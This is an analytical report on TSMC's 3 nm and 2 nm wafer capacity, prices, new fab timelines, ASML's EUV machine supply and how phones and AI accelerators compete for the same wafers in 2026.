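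TSMC does not publish wafer prices either. One way to estimate them is to work backwards from Epoch AI's estimate of wafer production for an earlier period. Epoch AI divided TSMC's revenue from each node by estimated prices, then used TSMC's 90% market share to scale the result up to a worldwide total. This gave 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers for roughly September 2024 to August 2025, when manufacturers made the dies for accelerators produced in 2025.

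That total covers everything from 3 nm to 5 nm at all foundries, and TSMC accounts for 2.9 to 3.15 million of the wafers. Adding a third of TSMC's 2024 revenue from the two nodes to two thirds of its 2025 revenue from them, the weighting Epoch AI uses for volumes, gives about $65 billion, or $58 billion without packaging and other services. The average wafer price was therefore $18,500 to $22,500, depending on which revenue figure is consistent with Epoch AI's prices. A 3 nm wafer costs more than a 5 nm one. Assuming a 25% premium, the 3 nm price in that period was $21,000 to $26,000.

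The same premium implies that N3 would account for about a third of Epoch AI's 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers, or roughly a million in the year (80,000 to 90,000 a month). The full total works out to nearly 280,000 wafers a month, about three times too high as an estimate of leading-edge capacity. Press figures for N3 suggest 1.8 to 2.0 million wafer starts in 2026, depending on how early in the year the new capacity arrived, so N3 production has roughly doubled since the period Epoch AI covered.

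### Checking the N3 figures

TSMC's N3 wafers brought in $13.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $4.62 billion a month. Dividing that monthly revenue by each reported monthly capacity gives the average price per wafer if the capacity figure is right and the lines were full. The table shows this price for N3 and for N2, which brought in $1.12 billion a month.

| Node | Wafers a month | Where the figure comes from | Implied price per wafer |
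|---|---|---|---|
| N3 | 125,000 | End of 2025 | $37,000 |
| N3 | 160,000 | Q2 2026, low | $28,900 |
| N3 | 175,000 | Q2 2026, high | $26,400 |
| N3 | 180,000 | End of 2026 | $25,700 |
| N3 | 210,000 | Mid-2027 | $22,000 |
| N2 | 50,000–60,000 | Starts, first half of 2026 | $22,400–18,700 |
| N2 | 90,000 | End of 2026, low | $12,500 |
| N2 | 120,000 | End of 2026, high | $9,300 |

For N3 the two methods roughly agree. The second-quarter range implies a price of $26,400 to $28,900 a wafer, somewhat more than the $21,000 to $26,000 of a year earlier, but prices have risen since then. TechNode reported that TSMC was planning to raise 3 nm prices again in the second half of 2026, by up to 15%. A 15% increase on the year-earlier range would give about $24,500 to $30,000.

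The calculation also rules out some combinations of price and volume. At an average of $20,000 a wafer, TSMC would have had to sell 231,000 N3 wafers a month, more than the forecast for the middle of 2027. If the lines had still been at their end-of-2025 level, the average price would have had to be $37,000, which no other evidence supports. Rounding in the published share changes the results by only 1.5%. The assumption that packaging and other services make up 10% of revenue matters more. If they made up 15%, every implied price would fall by about 6%.

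Growth over time is a second test. Revenue from N3 wafers rose 63% between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, while reported capacity rose 23% to 46%. Higher prices could explain much of the difference, but probably not all if capacity grew by only 23%.

The timing of production also suggests that the lines produced more than their rated capacity. Wafers sold in the third quarter entered the fab between about March and early June, when N3 capacity was still rising. If rated capacity averaged 150,000 wafers a month over that period and each wafer sold for $27,000, the third-quarter revenue would imply output of 171,000 wafers a month, or 114% of capacity. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed price, so it shows only that the revenue is compatible with utilization above 100%, which Chiam and colleagues expected for the second half of the year.

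### How a line can run above 100%

Utilization can exceed 100% because nominal capacity is a planning figure. It depends on how many hours the machines are expected to run, how fast they process each wafer and how many steps the product needs. Improving any of these raises output without a new machine.

Suppose the slowest group of machines on a line can perform a million passes a month when it is available 85% of the time, and the plan allows 20 passes for each wafer. The line's nominal capacity is then 50,000 wafers a month. If engineers reduce breakdowns and maintenance so that the machines are available 90% of the time, the line can process 52,900. If the product mix also shifts towards designs that need 19 passes, it can process 55,700, or 111% of nominal capacity. The mix matters at N3 because its variants have quite different numbers of EUV layers.

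A fab can also use machines on one node's lines to do some of the work for another. TSMC described this on its July call as "flexible capacity support among N7, N5, and N3 nodes." Wafers made this way would count as N3 output even though some of the machines are counted in N5's capacity. TSMC is also permanently converting 5 nm tools, which, unlike this sharing, raises N3's rated capacity and lowers N5's.

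None of this leaves much room for further growth. A line already running at 110% of its rated capacity has used up the easy improvements, and running the machines harder makes wafers wait longer between steps. A figure above 100% may also mean that the rating was out of date.

### Why N2 sales trail N2 capacity

Taken literally, the capacity of 90,000 to 120,000 wafers in the table's N2 rows would mean that TSMC sells its newest wafers for half the price of N3 wafers or less, which seems implausible. The trade press has commonly put the price of an N2 wafer at about $30,000, though TSMC has not confirmed this. At that price, the company would have sold about 37,000 N2 wafers a month in the third quarter. A price of $25,000 would raise the estimate to 45,000 a month, and $35,000 would lower it to 32,000.

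Part of the gap arises because the capacity figures are for December and the sales are from July to September. The time a wafer spends in the fab widens it. Suppose N2 starts rise evenly from 60,000 a month at the end of June to 100,000 at the end of December. If wafers spend 17 weeks in the fab, those finished at the end of December were started at the beginning of September, when starts were about 74,000 a month. Sales would then be about a quarter lower than starts, even if every wafer were good and TSMC delivered it the same day. Steady production would eliminate this difference, which is why it is smaller for N3, where production is growing more slowly.

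TSMC's accounts show this buildup of wafers. The company held 87 days of inventory at the end of the second quarter, seven more than three months earlier, and chief financial officer Wendell Huang attributed the increase mainly to the N2 ramp. Inventory fell to 82 days in the third quarter as TSMC shipped more wafers, according to 张. Huang also attributed most of a 1.3-percentage-point fall in gross margin to the ramp. A new node typically lowers gross margin because the machines cost the same whether or not they are fully used.

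The delay between starting a wafer and selling it does not fully explain the gap. At Wedbush's figure of 50,000 to 60,000 starts a month, TSMC would have started 250,000 to 300,000 N2 wafers between January and the beginning of June, early enough to sell them by the end of September. But N2 sales in the second and third quarters were about $4.4 billion, or 148,000 wafers at $30,000 each, and first-quarter sales were too small to appear in the published revenue shares.

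A simple explanation for the gap of 100,000 wafers or more is that the estimate describes installed capacity, or the level reached towards the end of the half-year, and that average starts were lower. Engineers also use wafers that no customer buys to qualify machines and tune a new process, and finished wafers can wait in stock, but it would take a lot of both to account for a gap this large.

TSMC's own growth targets fit a lower figure for 2026 better. Wedbush's path averages about 67,000 starts a month over 2026. If annual capacity more than doubles from there, it must average over 135,000 a month in 2027, well above the 110,000 that 정 gives for the middle of that year. For 110,000 to be the 2027 average, the 2026 average would have to be under 55,000. Alternatively, the supplier figures for 2027 may already be too low, as 董's report of a 120,000 target for December 2026 suggests.

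董 reports that Cliff Hou, a senior vice-president at TSMC, expects first-year N2 output to be 45% higher than N3's was in 2023, with five fabs increasing production at once. Hou also expects N2 capacity to grow by 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, which would multiply it by 2.9 over the two years. If Wei's forecast that it will more than double in 2027 uses the same measure, growth in 2028 would be less than 45%, well below the 2027 rate.

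## How new wafer capacity is built, and why it came late

A leading-edge fab takes three to five years from the start of construction to reach full output. TSMC therefore settled most of its 2026 supply of 3 nm wafers between about 2021 and 2024, when accelerators used almost none of them. The company began spending much more in 2025, and most of the resulting wafers will arrive in 2028 and 2029.

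### From bare land to full output

Building a fab takes two to three years and ramping it up takes another one to two, Wei told analysts in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). In January 2026, the company's Arizona site had a project at each stage of this process, according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

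| Stage | Arizona project at that stage in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Land | A second large plot, just bought |
| Permits | Fourth fab and first packaging plant |
| Construction | Third fab |
| Machine installation | Second fab, with the building complete and machines due during 2026 |
| Volume production | First fab, since the fourth quarter of 2024 |

A site also needs electricity. When an analyst asked in January whether data centres would have enough power, Wei replied that he worried first about the supply in Taiwan, because TSMC's own expansion depends on it.

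A new chip factory needs a cleanroom with filtered air, a steady temperature, floors that damp vibration, and pipes that bring in gases, chemicals and very pure water. Machines cannot go in until this space is ready, so a company with money and machines on order can still be short of capacity. In April a JPMorgan analyst suggested that cleanroom space was holding TSMC back. Wei answered that TSMC was working with builders and equipment suppliers to speed up both construction and equipment deliveries.

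Installing the machines and qualifying the line can take more than a year. The second Arizona building was complete by January 2026, and TSMC expects volume production there in the third quarter of 2027, at least a year and a half later. During qualification, engineers check each machine, then run test wafers to see whether the whole line makes working chips at an acceptable yield. Because each wafer spends months in the fab, a team that waits for the results of one full run before starting the next can complete only about three runs a year. Engineers save time by testing parts of the process separately, but customers still need finished chips to approve.

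The ramp to full capacity delays supply further. Suppose a fab designed for 30,000 wafers a month begins volume production in April 2027 and increases output evenly over 18 months until it reaches capacity. By the end of December it will have started 67,500 wafers, compared with 360,000 in a full year at capacity. A wafer takes about half a year to become an accelerator, so only the 7,500 started by the end of June contribute to 2027 shipments. Those wafers would supply about 49,000 accelerators, at the six and a half Rubins per wafer that SemiAnalysis's figures imply.

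### The fabs on the way

In January TSMC still planned to add N3 capacity mainly by converting older lines, and it had not decided which technology its second Japanese fab would use. By April it planned three additional N3 fabs, and in October it added a fourth. The table combines the April announcement with the October dates in the transcript that 张 published.

| N3 fab | Progress | Volume production |
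|---|---|---|
| Tainan, first addition | Announced in April 2026, on schedule in October | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Machine installation under way in October | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, second addition | Announced in October 2026 | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | Construction under way by January 2026; N3 chosen by April | 2028 |

Both Tainan dates are less than two years after the announcement. Since a fab takes at least two years to build, TSMC must have had buildings under way, or space it could reassign, before the announcement. As the Japanese fab shows, a company can start construction before deciding which node the building will serve, so it can invest part of the money early and commit to the machines later.

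Taiwan would be the quickest place to add N3 capacity, but newer nodes also need land there. TSMC said in April that it gives its newest node priority for that land because the first production lines need to work closely with its research teams. Part of the N3 expansion is therefore going abroad. Fabs there cost more to run, and wafers made in Arizona have had to return to Taiwan for packaging and testing, as Stratechery notes.

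TSMC is expanding N2 capacity in several phases at Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. Global Semi Research, cited in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC ups revenue guidance and capex buoyed by multiyear AI megatrend*, expects Hsinchu's capacity to stay roughly level over the coming years while Kaohsiung's grows rapidly. Kaohsiung would then supply most of the growth in N2-family capacity, which Wei forecasts will more than double in 2027. TSMC is also preparing capacity for A14, which is due in volume in 2028. The second Tainan addition and the Japanese fab are due the same year, so all three will need machines at about the same time.

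TSMC's announced plant and investment totals include packaging as well as wafer production. In October it had nearly 20 fabs under construction worldwide. It plans 13 in Taiwan, a count that includes packaging plants, and five or six elsewhere over the next several years. In July it added $100 billion to its Arizona programme, bringing the total to $265 billion. Wei said the money would pay for perhaps four or more further plants, including packaging, and that the schedule would depend on the market. Without dates, the investment total can't be used to work out how many wafers it will add in a particular year.

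### Getting more from existing fabs

Wei said in January that the year's capital spending would add almost nothing to supply in 2026 and only a little in 2027. TSMC is relying on its existing fabs for those two years.

Converting N5 lines in Tainan is the largest of these measures. N5 and N3 use many of the same kinds of machines, so TSMC can adapt an existing line faster than it can build a new one. However, an N3 wafer needs more processing. If an N5 wafer takes 14 EUV exposures and an N3 wafer takes 20 (both assumed values), EUV machines that could process 10,000 N5 wafers a month could process 7,000 N3 wafers. TSMC would also need to add other machines wherever the N3 process has extra steps.

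Conversion also takes wafers away from Blackwell, which uses the N5 family. If TSMC moves 10,000 wafers a month from Blackwell to Rubin, and yields and die sizes are equal, the number of accelerators falls by 30%. But each Rubin has about 60% more transistors than a Blackwell, so the total number of transistors rises by 12%. The conversion therefore increases accelerator supply if supply is measured in computing power, but not if it is measured in packages.

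TSMC shares machines between its N7, N5 and N3 lines, but N7 lines mostly use 193 nm light. They can therefore take over some of N3's coarser layers but generally not its EUV layers. If N3's EUV machines are the bottleneck, moving coarser layers to N7 lines doesn't increase N3 output.

Productivity gains are small in percentage terms but arrive quickly. Wei gave 1 or 2% as an example of what TSMC had gained from using AI in its own fabs. At 180,000 N3 wafers a month, that is an extra 1,800 to 3,600, enough for roughly 12,000 to 23,000 Rubins if there is sufficient packaging and memory.

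TSMC can also reuse space. It plans to wind down Fab 2, which processes 6-inch wafers, and Fab 5, which processes 8-inch wafers, and use the rooms to support leading-edge products. That could mean packaging or testing as well as wafer production.

### Spending and planning

TSMC spent $101 billion on new capacity and equipment from 2023 to 2025. Subtracting the published figures for 2024 and 2025 leaves about $30 billion for 2023. Its total of $167 billion for 2021 to 2025 implies an average of $33 billion a year in 2021 and 2022. Spending therefore fell slightly in 2023, just as demand for AI began to grow rapidly, and did not rise sharply until 2025.

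| Year | Capital spending, $ billion | Revenue, $ billion | Spending as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 29.8 | about 90 | 33% |
| 2025 | 40.9 | 122 | 34% |
| 2026, planned | 60–64 | about 176, forecast | 34–36% |

The last column shows that TSMC has kept its spending fairly steady relative to revenue. Its spending has doubled in two years, but its revenue has nearly doubled too. Huang told investors in April that he did not expect a sudden surge in spending relative to revenue. A company that expected a severe shortage and wanted to end it quickly would probably let that ratio rise for a few years.

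Growth in spending also overstates growth in wafer capacity. In January, TSMC said that N2 capacity costs substantially more to build than the same amount of N3 capacity, and that A14 will cost more still. TSMC first budgeted $52 billion to $56 billion for 2026, then raised the figure in July. Wei attributed the increase mainly to stronger demand and secondly to higher machine prices.

Analysts expect another increase in 2027. According to 张, the average forecast in a Bloomberg survey was $75 billion, while Goldman Sachs expected $85 billion and UBS $90 billion. Most of the wafers from that spending would not reach customers until 2029 or later.

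TSMC developed its expansion practices when growth was slower. Its total capacity has historically grown at a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year, according to 박지은's *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (2026), a Korean report on the October call. Until 2026 it did not normally expand a node that had reached its target capacity. That practice made sense while the largest customers moved to each new node soon after it opened. A UBS analyst observed in January that a node's revenue used to peak in its second or third year of production. N3 entered production at the end of 2022, and Nvidia's GPUs moved to it in its fourth year, when under the old practice TSMC would have stopped adding capacity.

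TSMC decides how much to build by comparing its own view of the market with the orders customers expect to place, and it discounts the customers' figures. Wei said in July that he believed each customer's forecast, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". If three designers each plan to win half of a market, their honest forecasts add up to 150% of it. A shortage can inflate the total further, because a customer who expects to receive only part of an order has a reason to ask for more.

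To correct for this, TSMC talks to the cloud companies that buy from its customers. Before setting the 2026 budget, Wei spent three or four months asking them what they used AI for and checking their finances. TSMC also tracks data-centre buildings, racks and power, and by October it had sent teams to inspect sites in the United States. These checks can help TSMC spot chips that would end up in storage, but they are less useful for deciding how much capacity to build for 2029, because most of the data centres that would use the chips made then do not exist yet.

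### Whether TSMC built too little

Stratechery argues that TSMC caused the shortage by failing to respond to the AI boom. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and cloud companies then greatly increased their investment, yet TSMC's capital spending fell in both 2023 and 2024. By late 2025 Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta were all reporting more demand than they could serve. In Stratechery's view, TSMC avoided the risk of empty fabs by shifting risk to these companies, which could lose revenue for lack of chips.

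The same essay accepts that TSMC's caution was rational. Most of a foundry's costs are for buildings and machines, which it has to pay for whether or not customers order wafers. Wei said in January that careless spending would be "a big disaster" for TSMC.

Suppose, for illustration, that an N2 line for 50,000 wafers a month costs $20 billion, which TSMC writes off over five years. Depreciation is then $4 billion a year, or about $6,700 per wafer when the line is full and $13,300 when it is half full. At the commonly reported N2 price of around $30,000 per wafer, revenue from the half-full line would still cover the depreciation. Opening a single fab too early would therefore reduce TSMC's profits without endangering the company. The danger would come from a general slump, in which many fabs lost orders at once and customers could bargain for lower prices.

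Conditions in 2023 also support TSMC's case. Its N5 lines had spare capacity that year, so more wafer capacity would not have produced more H100s. Even in 2025, AI chips used little of TSMC's N3 capacity, and if TSMC had opened more N3 fabs in 2024, it would have had to find other customers for them for about two years.

This defence is weaker for decisions made in 2024. TSMC says its customers now work with it at least two to three years before a product arrives, and that it has a good idea of their plans several years ahead. So it must have known fairly early that Nvidia and Google intended to move to N3, though it could not know how many chips they would sell. A fab started in early 2024 could have begun production in 2026 or early 2027, when those wafers were needed. TSMC could also have started more buildings, which cost a fraction as much as equipped fabs, and postponed the orders for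 machines, as it later did in Japan.

Stratechery concludes that only a credible competitor would make TSMC invest more. Wei has made conflicting statements about this. In April he said TSMC plans capacity around customers' demand, not its competitors, but in July he said it always considers the competition. Since January the company has raised its 2026 budget by $8 billion and added four N3 fabs to its plans, but customers' demand rose over the same months, so the change does not show whether demand or competition mattered more.

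The shortage has continued despite the increase in spending. In October TSMC expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. 郑 reported that Wei said customers were still raising their forecasts and that he could not tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow.

### How many EUV machines a fab needs

Even if TSMC had unlimited money and finished cleanrooms, it would still need EUV machines, which it can buy only from ASML. The number needed for 10,000 wafers a month is

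M = 10,000 × E / (730 × T × U)

E is the number of EUV exposures per wafer, T is the number of wafers a machine exposes per hour, U is the share of hours in which the machine does productive work, and 730 is the number of hours in an average month. E counts exposures instead of layers because the finest layers can need two exposures.

TSMC does not publish these values for N3 or N2, so the table uses assumptions. ASML rates its current standard machine at about 220 wafers an hour, but at a low exposure dose. Many production layers need a higher dose, which slows each exposure. The machine also loses time to maintenance, test wafers and gaps in the workflow.

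| Case | Exposures per wafer | Wafers per hour | Productive time | Machines per 10,000 monthly wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 18 | 180 | 90% | 1.5 |
| Middle | 20 | 120 | 85% | 2.7 |
| Unfavourable | 25 | 80 | 80% | 5.4 |

In the middle case, one machine supports about 3,700 wafers a month, enough for 24,000 Rubins at six and a half per wafer. If that machine arrived three months late and everything else was ready, TSMC would lose about 11,000 wafers.

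### Whether ASML can make enough

ASML (2026) reported in July that it could make around 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. That is more than 45% above the 2025 figure, according to *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), StatementDog's summary of ASML's July call. ASML planned to raise output by 30% for 2027, to about 85, and was studying another 30% increase for 2028, which would bring it to about 110. JPMorgan analysts who met ASML's finance chief reported that the company was looking for ways to exceed 110, according to Insider Monkey's *ASML Eyes 110+ EUV Tools in 2028 as AI Chip Demand Accelerates*.

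Press estimates of TSMC's plans suggest that it will add very roughly 100,000 wafers a month of N3 and N2 capacity in 2027. This would take 27 EUV machines in the middle case (equal to 41% of ASML's 2026 output), 15 in the favourable case (23%) and 54 in the unfavourable case (82%). Many of the machines have to come from ASML's 2026 output because installation and qualification take months. TSMC can reduce the number of new machines it needs by converting N5 lines or upgrading machines it already owns.

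ASML sells EUV machines to TSMC, Samsung and Intel for logic, and to memory makers for advanced DRAM, including the dies in HBM. StatementDog reports that ASML expected its sales of systems for memory to grow by more than 75% in 2026, compared with more than 25% for advanced logic. These figures include other types of machine, but memory makers are clearly increasing their orders faster. EUV machines therefore affect both W and H in the minimum formula for accelerators. A machine sold to a memory maker can help relieve an HBM shortage, while the same machine at TSMC would increase the supply of wafers.

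Each EUV machine adds to output for as long as it runs, so capacity builds up over several years of deliveries. ASML would deliver about 260 machines from 2026 to 2028 if annual deliveries rose to 85 and then 110. If half of them went to leading-edge logic, they would support about 480,000 additional wafers a month in the middle case and 240,000 in the unfavourable one. TSMC's reported plans for N3 and N2 would probably add around 200,000 wafers a month by 2028, though this is a loose estimate. EUV supply would therefore exceed what those plans need by a wide margin in the middle case, but by almost nothing in the unfavourable case once Samsung and Intel had taken their share.

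After 2028, whether EUV machines limit wafer capacity depends on how fast that capacity has to grow. N3 and N2 together should have a capacity of 270,000 to 300,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026. If leading-edge capacity doubled every two years from 300,000, the industry would have to add an average of 300,000 wafers a month in each of 2029 and 2030. In the middle case, that would take about 80 new EUV machines a year for logic, but logic would get only 55 if it received half of an annual output of 110. On these assumptions, EUV would become a limit before 2030 unless ASML expanded to around 160 machines a year, memory makers took a smaller share or each machine exposed more wafers. In the favourable case, logic would need only 46 machines a year, and EUV would not be a limit.

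ASML's newer high-NA machines, which print finer features, are unlikely to make much difference before 2030, when TSMC plans to start using them. A second large campus in Eindhoven could supply additional standard machines. Construction there began in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026).

ASML became less confident about supply during the autumn. On 14 October its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that planned supply in both 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet customers' demand, Xinhua reported. Some customers wanted to place orders for 2029 and 2030. ASML was looking for ways to expand further, especially from 2028. Fouquet's statement covers ASML's machines in general, so it doesn't show that EUV machines are in the shortest supply. ASML also makes the 193 nm immersion machines that fabs use for less demanding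 layers, and it planned to increase its capacity for those by 30% in 2027 as well.

A tight market for chipmaking machines could leave TSMC's expansion plans intact while making them harder to exceed. In July TSMC told investors, "we do not foresee any bottlenecks to our capacity expansion plans." In October TSMC's Huang said that equipment supply was tight, but that TSMC had worked closely with its suppliers in advance, according to the transcript published by 张. Both statements can be true because TSMC draws up its plans with its suppliers, so the plans already reflect the number of machines it expects to receive. TSMC would have to exceed those plans to close the gap with demand sooner.

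TSMC's spending in the last quarter of 2026 offers a rough check on whether machines and buildings are arriving on time. The company spent $40.6 billion in the first nine months, so it needs to spend between $19.4 billion and $23.4 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its budget. The most it has spent in any quarter of 2026 so far is $15.7 billion. A large shortfall could mean delays, although the timing of payments could also cause one.

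## How phones, PCs and AI compete for the same wafers

SemiAnalysis estimates that phones, PCs and other products outside AI use about 40% of N3 output in 2026. Those wafers could be used for accelerators without any new machines, but moving a quarter of the phone wafers would give AI only about a tenth more N3 wafers than it already has. Phone sales collapsed in 2026, but mostly among cheaper models, few of which use N3 chips.

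### Who uses N3 and N2

Until 2026, N3 was used mainly for phone and PC chips. The table combines customer lists from Chiam and colleagues with N2 plans and bookings from other reports.

| Customer | Products on N3 | N2 and later |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | iPhone processors A17 to A19, Mac processors M3 to M5 | Raising N2 bookings |
| Qualcomm | Snapdragon 8 Elite phone processors | Raising N2 bookings |
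| MediaTek | Dimensity phone processors, some car and PC chips | Raising N2 bookings |
| Intel | Lunar Lake and Arrow Lake PC processors | – |
| Nvidia | Rubin, Vera, network switches | Raising N2 bookings; Feynman on A16 |
| Google | TPU v7 and v8 | – |
| Amazon | Trainium3, Graviton | – |
| AMD | MI350, supporting tiles of MI400 | Compute dies of MI400 |
| Meta | MTIA accelerators, in low volumes | – |

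In its March 2026 model, SemiAnalysis put AI's share of N3 output at just under 60% for 2026 and 86% for 2027, counting host CPUs and network chips as well as accelerators. For 2026, SemiAnalysis assumes that Rubin ramps up, that Google's TPU volumes rise steeply, and that Trainium3 wafers, started early in the year, become chips in the second half. It also assumes that phone and PC customers use the remaining N3 capacity that year. For 2027, it assumes that many phone processors move to N2.

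Press figures for capacity suggest 1.8 to 2.0 million N3 wafer starts in 2026, so AI's share would be roughly 1.1 million. SemiAnalysis counts 437,000 for phones, or 23% of the 1.9 million midpoint. That leaves about 340,000 for PCs and everything else.

TrendForce forecast that AI would use 36% of 3 nm capacity in 2026, a much lower share than SemiAnalysis forecast. The two forecasts may differ mainly in what they count. SemiAnalysis's share is about 1.6 times TrendForce's, and a Rubin rack has 1.5 to 1.75 times as much leading-edge silicon as its GPUs alone, so the forecasts would roughly agree if TrendForce counted only accelerators.

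Wei said on TSMC's April call that the company can't tell whether a CPU will go into an AI server or a conventional one, so it leaves CPUs out of its AI figures. Any estimate of AI's share that includes host CPUs therefore depends on an outsider's guess about how many go into AI servers.

Since March, phone sales have fallen further than SemiAnalysis expected, which could raise AI's 2026 share. Nvidia has also shifted some wafer starts from Rubin back to Blackwell, which could lower it.

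### How customers get wafers

Customers commit to a node long before they need the wafers. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) reports that most companies finalise their chip designs one to three years ahead. A company that designed a 2026 product for TSMC's N3 can't take the same design to Samsung when TSMC runs short of capacity. The company has to wait, sell its older product for longer or redesign the chip.

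TSMC can't add much capacity at short notice either, so customers who order early have an advantage. According to TrendForce, Nvidia was among the first to anticipate the shortage. It secured large volumes of 4 nm and 3 nm wafers, along with CoWoS, HBM, circuit boards and the special glass cloth used in package substrates. Google was slower to secure critical components, and the resulting shortages limited its growth. Patel gave a similar account in a March interview. In notes on the interview, Kandek (2026) wrote that Nvidia had locked in GPU and memory contracts for several years.

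Foundry customers can strengthen their claim to capacity by paying in advance or promising to buy a minimum number of wafers. This gives the foundry money for machines and moves part of the risk of weak sales to the customer. A phone company that must pay for its wafers anyway has less reason to give them up when sales fall. TSMC does not disclose how much N3 capacity customers have reserved on such terms.

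Allocations also change during the year. In September, Chen reported that TSMC was reallocating advanced capacity as major customers changed their orders. Some of these choices are between AI chips. Wei said on TSMC's July call that the company works with customers to balance the supply of CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators, all of which need the same nodes. A customer such as AMD, which sells both computer processors and accelerators, may be able to shift part of its own allotment from one to the other.

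Companies without enough wafers have to limit their sales. TechNode, citing DigiTimes, reported in March that some chip companies were reluctant to accept orders because they weren't assured of 3 nm capacity. Chiam and colleagues expected phone and PC companies in this position to sell existing products for longer or move straight to N2.

### Whether AI buyers get priority

Chiam and colleagues write that AI customers are receiving "clear priority over consumer electronics" in 2026. Their reasons are that AI has driven most of TSMC's growth, that AI buyers will do almost anything to get more chips, that AI companies' long commitments make future orders easier to predict, and that large AI chips have higher prices. The last reason is weaker because TSMC sells wafers, and a wafer of large dies doesn't automatically earn it more than a wafer of small ones, though AI chips do bring in additional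 packaging revenue.

In April, Wei said "we do not pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers". That can be true even if AI gets most of the new wafers. Suppose a line makes 100 wafers, and phone companies ask for 45 and AI companies for 95. If TSMC gives everyone the same fraction of their request, phones get 32 wafers and AI gets 68. If AI companies then raise their request to 135, phone companies get only 25, even though the rule and their own request haven't changed.

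Showing that TSMC favours AI in a stronger sense would require evidence that it cut confirmed phone orders to make room for accelerators. Neither TSMC nor SemiAnalysis has published any. Better evidence may come in 2027, when SemiAnalysis expects makers of phone and PC products still on N3 to get fewer wafers than they want.

### Why TSMC doesn't charge what the shortage would allow

TSMC has raised wafer prices, but by far less than it would take to reduce demand to what it can make. In June, *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, 'It will be a long time before...'* (Morales, 2026) reported that Wei had told shareholders he would keep prices stable. Later reports of increases of up to 15% for 3 nm wafers suggest that "stable" allows moderate rises.

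A Deutsche Bank analyst said on the July call that he thought everyone listening assumed demand for 3 nm and newer nodes was 30 to 50% above supply. Wei gave no figure but called the gap very big. The price increase needed to close a 40% gap depends on how much customers cut orders as prices rise. The price would have to rise by 40% if each 1% increase cut orders by 1%, but it would have to almost quadruple if each 1% increase cut orders by only 0.25%.

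Accelerator makers would probably cut their orders only slightly if wafer prices rose, because the wafer is a small part of what their customers pay. At $27,000 per N3 wafer and six and a half Rubins per wafer (SemiAnalysis's figure), each Rubin uses about $4,200 worth of wafer, while leading accelerators sell for tens of thousands of dollars. The same wafer makes about 557 phone processors of 100 square millimetres, at a wafer cost of about $48 each.

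| Price of an N3 wafer | Wafer cost per phone processor | Wafer cost per Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| $27,000 | $48 | $4,200 |
| 15% higher | $56 | $4,800 |
| Four times as high | $194 | $16,600 |

Quadrupling the price of wafers would add nearly $150 to the cost of a phone, when phone makers are already paying much more for memory. Many of them would have to cut orders. Nvidia could absorb much of the increase or pass it on, so auctioning wafers would shift them from phones to AI faster than TSMC's present system does.

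Wei joked in July that he would like to charge four or five times as much, but said customers could not survive it and he did not want to squeeze them out of the market. TSMC also has commercial reasons for restraint. Phone companies have bought its newest nodes for years and would remain customers if AI spending fell. They can't leave quickly, because Wei estimates that adopting a new foundry's technology and reaching volume production takes about five years, but they can choose another foundry for a later product. On the October call, according to 张, Wei said TSMC did not intend to leave business for others.

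TSMC's margins are consistent with this account. In April, Huang expected N3's gross margin to reach the company average only in the second half of 2026, so it was below average in the first half even though N3 was one of the scarcest things TSMC sold. Depreciation held the margin down, but it would still have been much higher if TSMC had charged whatever the market would bear. Wei spoke with envy of a memory company's 86% gross margin when TSMC's own was 67.7%.

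Because the price of N3 wafers stays below the level that would balance supply and demand, customers also compete through early orders, commitments and close relations with TSMC. Some buyers who would pay more can't get more wafers. This protects phone makers for a time, and some N3 wafers that would be worth more to an accelerator company go into phones.

### From dearer memory to fewer phone wafers

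Expensive memory can shift wafers to AI even if TSMC never takes any away from phone companies. As memory makers devote more of their output to AI, phone makers pay more for DRAM and storage, so they raise prices or drop models that no longer make a profit. Consumers then buy fewer phones. Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek order fewer wafers for phone processors, and TSMC can offer the freed capacity to accelerator companies.

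In March, phone companies' orders still assumed growth of a few per cent in 2026, according to Chiam and colleagues, but SemiAnalysis already saw signs that a decline of just over 10% was more likely. Third-quarter shipments fell by about twice that. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) put them at 255.3 million, down 22%, the largest drop on its record. Rojas's *Memory chip costs drive smartphone shipments to 14-year low* (2026) reports that Counterpoint estimated a 20% fall, to the lowest third-quarter level since 2012, and that one of its analysts said the memory crisis had hit with full force for a second successive quarter. Omdia also estimated a 20% fall, after a fall of only 6% in the second quarter, according to Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments shrink 20% in Q3/2026 as memory crisis reshapes competition*.

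The first steps of the chain therefore happened as expected, but more strongly. The later steps are much less certain, because the fall was concentrated in phones that mostly use older nodes. Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments fall 20% year-on-year in Q3* cites Omdia figures showing that Apple's shipments were flat and Samsung's fell by 5%, while Xiaomi's fell by 29% and OPPO's by 39%. Of the total decline of about 64 million phones, Samsung accounted for 3 million and Apple for almost none. All other makers together shipped about 30% fewer phones than a year earlier.

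TSMC's management had expected something like this. According to a summary of the January call in StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, buyers of high-end phones and PCs are less sensitive to memory prices. In April Wei acknowledged a softer market but said high-end phones were doing better, which helped TSMC.

Phones use about 437,000 N3 wafers a year. At 557 good dies per wafer, those make about 243 million processors, enough for only about one phone in four at the third quarter's rate of sales. If Apple and Samsung phones use 70% of those wafers and their orders hold steady, while orders for the other 30% fall in line with the other makers' sales, TSMC could reassign 9% of the phone wafers. That is about 39,000 wafers a year, enough to make roughly 250,000 Rubins. This estimate is probably too high, because makers cut back their low-margin phones, according to Omdia, and those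 rarely have the newest processors.

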